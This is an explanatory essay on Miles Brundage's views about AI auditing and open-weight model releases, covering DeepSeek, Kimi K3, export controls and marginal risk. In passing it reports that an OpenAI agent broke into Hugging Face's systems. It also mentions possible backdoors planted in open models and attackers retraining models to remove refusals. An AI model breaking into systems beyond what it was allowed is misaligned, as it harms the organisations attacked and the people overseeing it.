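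The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. If the company wrote a public summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove. If a company refused access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it.

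These rules are a reasonable answer to developers who use safety as an excuse for secrecy. Under them, an auditor could have examined GPT-4's training data in confidence and told the public whether there was a good safety reason to keep it secret. But researchers outside the audit would still know too little to study or rebuild the model, so audits don't replace the scientific benefits of publication.

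### Can the auditors be independent?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He also feared that evaluators who work alongside staff would befriend them and then find it hard to criticise the company. AVERI's proposal handles redaction better because it lets someone other than the company settle disputes.

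Funding for auditors is a further difficulty. Brundage and colleagues pointed to Enron, whose collapse showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they assess. AVERI has a milder version of this problem. Brundage disclosed that its donors include current and former employees of leading AI companies, though no current executives, and that five companies, including OpenAI, had offered it API credits. No donor provides most of its money.

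A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how much access outsiders can get and how much they still depend on the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the role of OpenAI's agents in a hack known as the Hugging Face incident. As Hall and Thompson describe in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, including the agents' raw reasoning, and published a thorough report. There was so much text that METR used AI to help analyse it, but it wasn't sure it could trust the results. It also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for permission to run the analysis faster.

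## Open weights: a middle position, from Llama to DeepSeek and after

In January 2025, three months after leaving OpenAI, Brundage called himself an "open-source moderate" in an interview on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology (Schneider, 2025, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Anyone could download R1, whereas OpenAI had kept the weights private for o1, the reasoning model it had released only months earlier.

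By then open weights had a two-year history. Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 to set itself apart from companies that sold access to closed ones, as Fortune (2026) recounts. It gave the first version only to selected researchers, but the weights leaked. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi recalled the episode as a mistake not to repeat. Meta made later versions much easier to get. Lambert's (2026) timeline in *Open Language Models* also includes models from Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI, whose gpt-oss came out in August 2025. Brundage thought DeepSeek was even more committed to openness than Meta, which had attached caveats.

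### The argument for a middle position

Brundage spoke off the cuff, so his argument has gaps. Set out in steps, with the missing premises marked, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Many models should be open.
2. More capable models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems.
3. Society has not yet built good enough defences against such attacks.
4. *(Supplied)* A developer can't recall released weights or stop other people from removing a model's safeguards.
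5. *(Supplied)* A company deciding alone will give too little weight to harm that falls on outsiders.
6. So the government should have a say in whether a company releases its most capable models.
7. But cutting off open source completely would be a mistake.

The premise about recall and safeguards is easy to defend. OpenAI accepted it in its safety document for gpt-oss, warning that attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals and that OpenAI would have no way to revoke access. The premise about companies is close to what Brundage and his co-authors argued in their 2019 paper on cooperation. He still held something like it in July 2026, when, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, he asked a group of Nobel laureates where AI was headed "if each company is largely left to its own devices". He was talking about losing control of AI, though, not about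 open weights.

The case for government involvement also assumes that officials would decide better than companies. Brundage gave a reason to doubt this in the same interview, when he complained that the US Department of Commerce could barely update its chip rules in time for Nvidia's latest products. Judging a new model before release would take at least as much expertise and probably more speed.

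Brundage said that "someone like Mark Zuckerberg" shouldn't decide alone whether to release a highly capable model useful to foreign militaries. The model in his example had 10 billion parameters, which may have been a slip, since even GPT-3 was far larger. He gave no other threshold. He also didn't explain in the interview why cutting off open source would be a mistake, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already given one reason, that academics need open alternatives to check commercial systems.

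His caution is meant to be temporary. Once society has built its defences, he said, the US at least might feel more confident about "letting it rip". These defences included better protection against pandemics and cyberattacks, and ways to tell people from machines online without mass surveillance. Some would take much longer than others, since preparing for an engineered pandemic takes years, while a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days.

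Brundage did not say how anyone would know that the defences were ready. Thinking Machines Lab, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, is more specific in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It treats a model's safety and the world's readiness for it as separate questions, and proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports while helping defenders prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach to release and objects to treating openness as a goal in itself. Either scheme could fill in much of what Brundage left vague, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

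### Chinese models and the chips to run them

Some of Brundage's worries about open models did not involve anyone using them to build a weapon. He thought it was legitimate to ask who makes the models and what values they encode. He also said that nobody had sufficiently investigated whether governments might plant backdoors in them. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers can keep its data in-house, but the downloaded model would still contain any backdoor planted in it.

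He was also concerned that China might dominate open models. Soon after the interview, Brundage argued in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that US export controls might help it do so, because Chinese companies with fewer chips would concentrate on efficiency. The prediction has held up well. By September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). It is less clear whether a shortage of chips was the cause. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that a US official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models (training on their outputs). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

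Brundage nevertheless supports the export controls, because China would still need chips to run the best open models, even if it can download them for free. He asked listeners to imagine a model that nobody could improve or shrink further. A country would still want to use it for medicine, cybersecurity and homework at the same time, and to have it make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each hard problem. He compared this to preferring an hour of Einstein's time to a minute.

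Kimi K3, a model Moonshot launched in July 2026, shows how much hardware this can take. Its weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), so just loading one copy would take about 20 Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

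This argument works well for countries and large companies, but not for a small group planning one attack, because the group could rent 20 chips or pay someone else to host the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chip controls therefore can't replace a decision about whether to publish the weights.

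### Has DeepSeek stayed open?

Brundage doubted that DeepSeek would keep its promise of long-term openness, saying, "I don't actually believe it will continue." He expected both the company's staff and the Chinese government to question the policy as its models became more capable.

Chinese open-weight releases have continued so far. Hedlin's list of open-weight models from September 2026 includes DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed that despite years of speculation about a crackdown "the open releases have kept coming". In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

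There are some signs of the second thoughts Brundage expected. Transformer cited a July Reuters report that China was considering restrictions on advanced models, which could include fewer open-weight releases.

Brundage gave no date, so his forecast could still come true. His reasoning was also about more dangerous models than DeepSeek had in 2025. Transformer similarly forecast in July 2026 that China would become more cautious once its models had serious hacking abilities, probably within six months. Even so, anyone who had planned in early 2025 for DeepSeek to stop releasing open weights soon would have been wrong for nearly two years.

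### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models matters to Brundage's position because it gives defenders time. After a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can prepare until an open model catches up and attackers can use that ability without a company monitoring them.

Most recent estimates put the lag at three to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, not counting K3. When K3 came out, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested that the overall gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

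Mozilla bases its own estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models reach a given length about 4.4 months later. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla also found that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this projection is very uncertain because the trends are based on a small number of models. Mozilla also campaigns for open technology, and Transformer noted that TIME had questioned a claim in the report's first edition that open models were only 3.3% behind.

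A lag of months would not have surprised Brundage. In his post on R1, he wrote that other companies had typically matched OpenAI's results within months, or at most a few years, using broadly similar methods and often for much less money. He concluded from this that the US could not keep a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* states the middle position more precisely. It argues that open models would ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that people could prepare for big risks. If open models seemed about to catch up, developers should have to offer a period of "responsible disclosure", perhaps by giving defenders API access before releasing the weights. Moonshot did something like this with K3, launching it as a hosted service on 16 July and releasing the weights on 27 July. Eleven days is long enough to fix some software, but it doesn't help against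 a biological threat.

### Does one more release make a difference?

A model's marginal risk is the harm its release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If existing tools let 5 out of 100 would-be attackers succeed and a new model raises that to 6, the release is responsible for one extra successful attack. Transformer applied this kind of reasoning to K3, arguing that it probably lacked the dangerous hacking abilities of the closed models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that releasing it posed few risks.

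This is a strong argument for most models, and it fits Brundage's view that many things should be open. But the answer depends on what a new model is compared with. If ten releases in a row each add one successful attack, a total of 5 rises to 15, although no single release looks alarming. Using readers' ratings of GPT-2's fake news to guide release decisions had the same weakness.

A hosted model and an open one can also pose different risks even when they score alike on tests, because a host can refuse a request or ban the customer. Transformer reported that when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how 52 models responded to dangerous biological requests, a small number of highly capable closed models had the strongest guardrails. An open model with similar knowledge could therefore add a good deal of risk.

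Actual cases of misuse don't settle the matter either. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed more than two dozen former Boko Haram members and learned that they had used chatbots to design bombs and plan attacks. The interviews show that violent groups want this help. But Boko Haram was making bombs before chatbots existed, so the interviews alone can't show how many more people it killed by using them.

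According to Transformer, the Trump administration was considering a rule based on marginal risk. American models would get an easier route to market if they were no more capable than the leading Chinese open models. Releasing such a model adds little to what attackers can already download. But the limit for everyone would then be set by whichever Chinese developer was willing to release the most capable model, which is no closer to what Brundage wanted than leaving the decision to Zuckerberg.

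### The 2026 argument over Chinese models

K3 was good enough to alarm Washington. One independent index ranked it third among all models, though Moonshot said it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", as Lawfare reported. By late July the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack, according to Fortune (2026). Leading industry figures, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed a ban. By September, in Mozilla's words, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

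The dispute was only partly about openness. In a discussion at the think tank CFR, one participant said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such, and that the worry was about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. Banning Chinese models might address Brundage's concerns about backdoors and foreign values by keeping them out of American companies. But it would do almost nothing about bioweapons or hacking because, as Thorbecke (2026) pointed out in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, everyone else in the world could still get the models.

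Brundage's own proposal has a similar problem, because a US government that reviews Meta's releases has no authority over Moonshot's. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests testing all models for dangerous abilities and barring those that fail from the American market. This would give Moonshot a reason to cooperate if it wanted American customers, but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed. Strict rules at home could also leave Chinese developers with little American competition, so Hedlin wants the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

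In his R1 post, Brundage argued that the US would have to compete and cooperate with China at the same time. He wanted the two countries to work together on measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Both have an interest in this, since an open model that could hack into anything would threaten Chinese networks as well as American ones. But he didn't say how they might agree on a limit for open releases, and without an agreed limit, national rules can only delay the spread of a capability.

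In late July many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights, hosted by Microsoft (2026). It argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* frames the concern as one of personal freedom: if AI becomes central to life, people who can't own a model may end up as "corporate serfs".

This is a hard objection for a moderate to answer. Brundage would leave many models open, which spreads some power. But he would hold back the most capable models, which would give their owners the most power over everyone else. Giving the government a say would limit the companies but add to the government's own power. Thezvi relayed a suggestion to let researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. That would at least help researchers, though ordinary users would still depend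 on the company.

The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, Hugging Face recently used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, as part of its response after an OpenAI agent broke into its systems, as Thorbecke noted. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, replied that open weights don't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, and early access through an API may not fully meet that need. But one case isn't enough to show which side gains more.

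### Three cases

Brundage's position is clearest for a small Llama model that runs on a laptop. Meta should be free to release it without asking the government, because plenty of similar models are already online, it could add little to a serious attack, and students and small companies benefit from having it.

DeepSeek R1 is a little harder to judge, but its release was probably acceptable on Brundage's premises. He compared the reasoning models of early 2025 to GPT-2, as early and unreliable examples of something that would improve quickly. He thought these models brought dangerous scenarios closer by speeding up research, but he did not say DeepSeek should have withheld R1.

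DeepSeek published R1's training method as well as its weights. OpenAI had not published a paper on how it trained o1, and many people assumed it had used some elaborate technique. DeepSeek's paper showed that fairly simple reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and is rewarded for success, was enough. Brundage mentioned that somebody at Berkeley had already announced a replication. A developer that withheld its weights but published such a method could still help rivals build a dangerous model. The 2018 report covered papers as well as models, but in his later remarks on open source Brundage mainly discusses models and doesn't say when a developer should keep a method secret.

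Brundage's position gives no clear answer on whether to release the weights of a more capable successor to Kimi K3. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, then between November 2026 and February 2027 they should match the best closed models of July 2026. Transformer already considered some of those closed models dangerous in July. An open model released between November and February might be just below or just above the level at which Brundage would want a government involved. To decide whether to release the weights, someone would need test results for the model with its safeguards removed, a limit agreed in advance, and some measure of how well hospitals, power companies and other likely targets could protect themselves. Even if this evidence favored withholding the weights, only China's government has direct authority over Moonshot.
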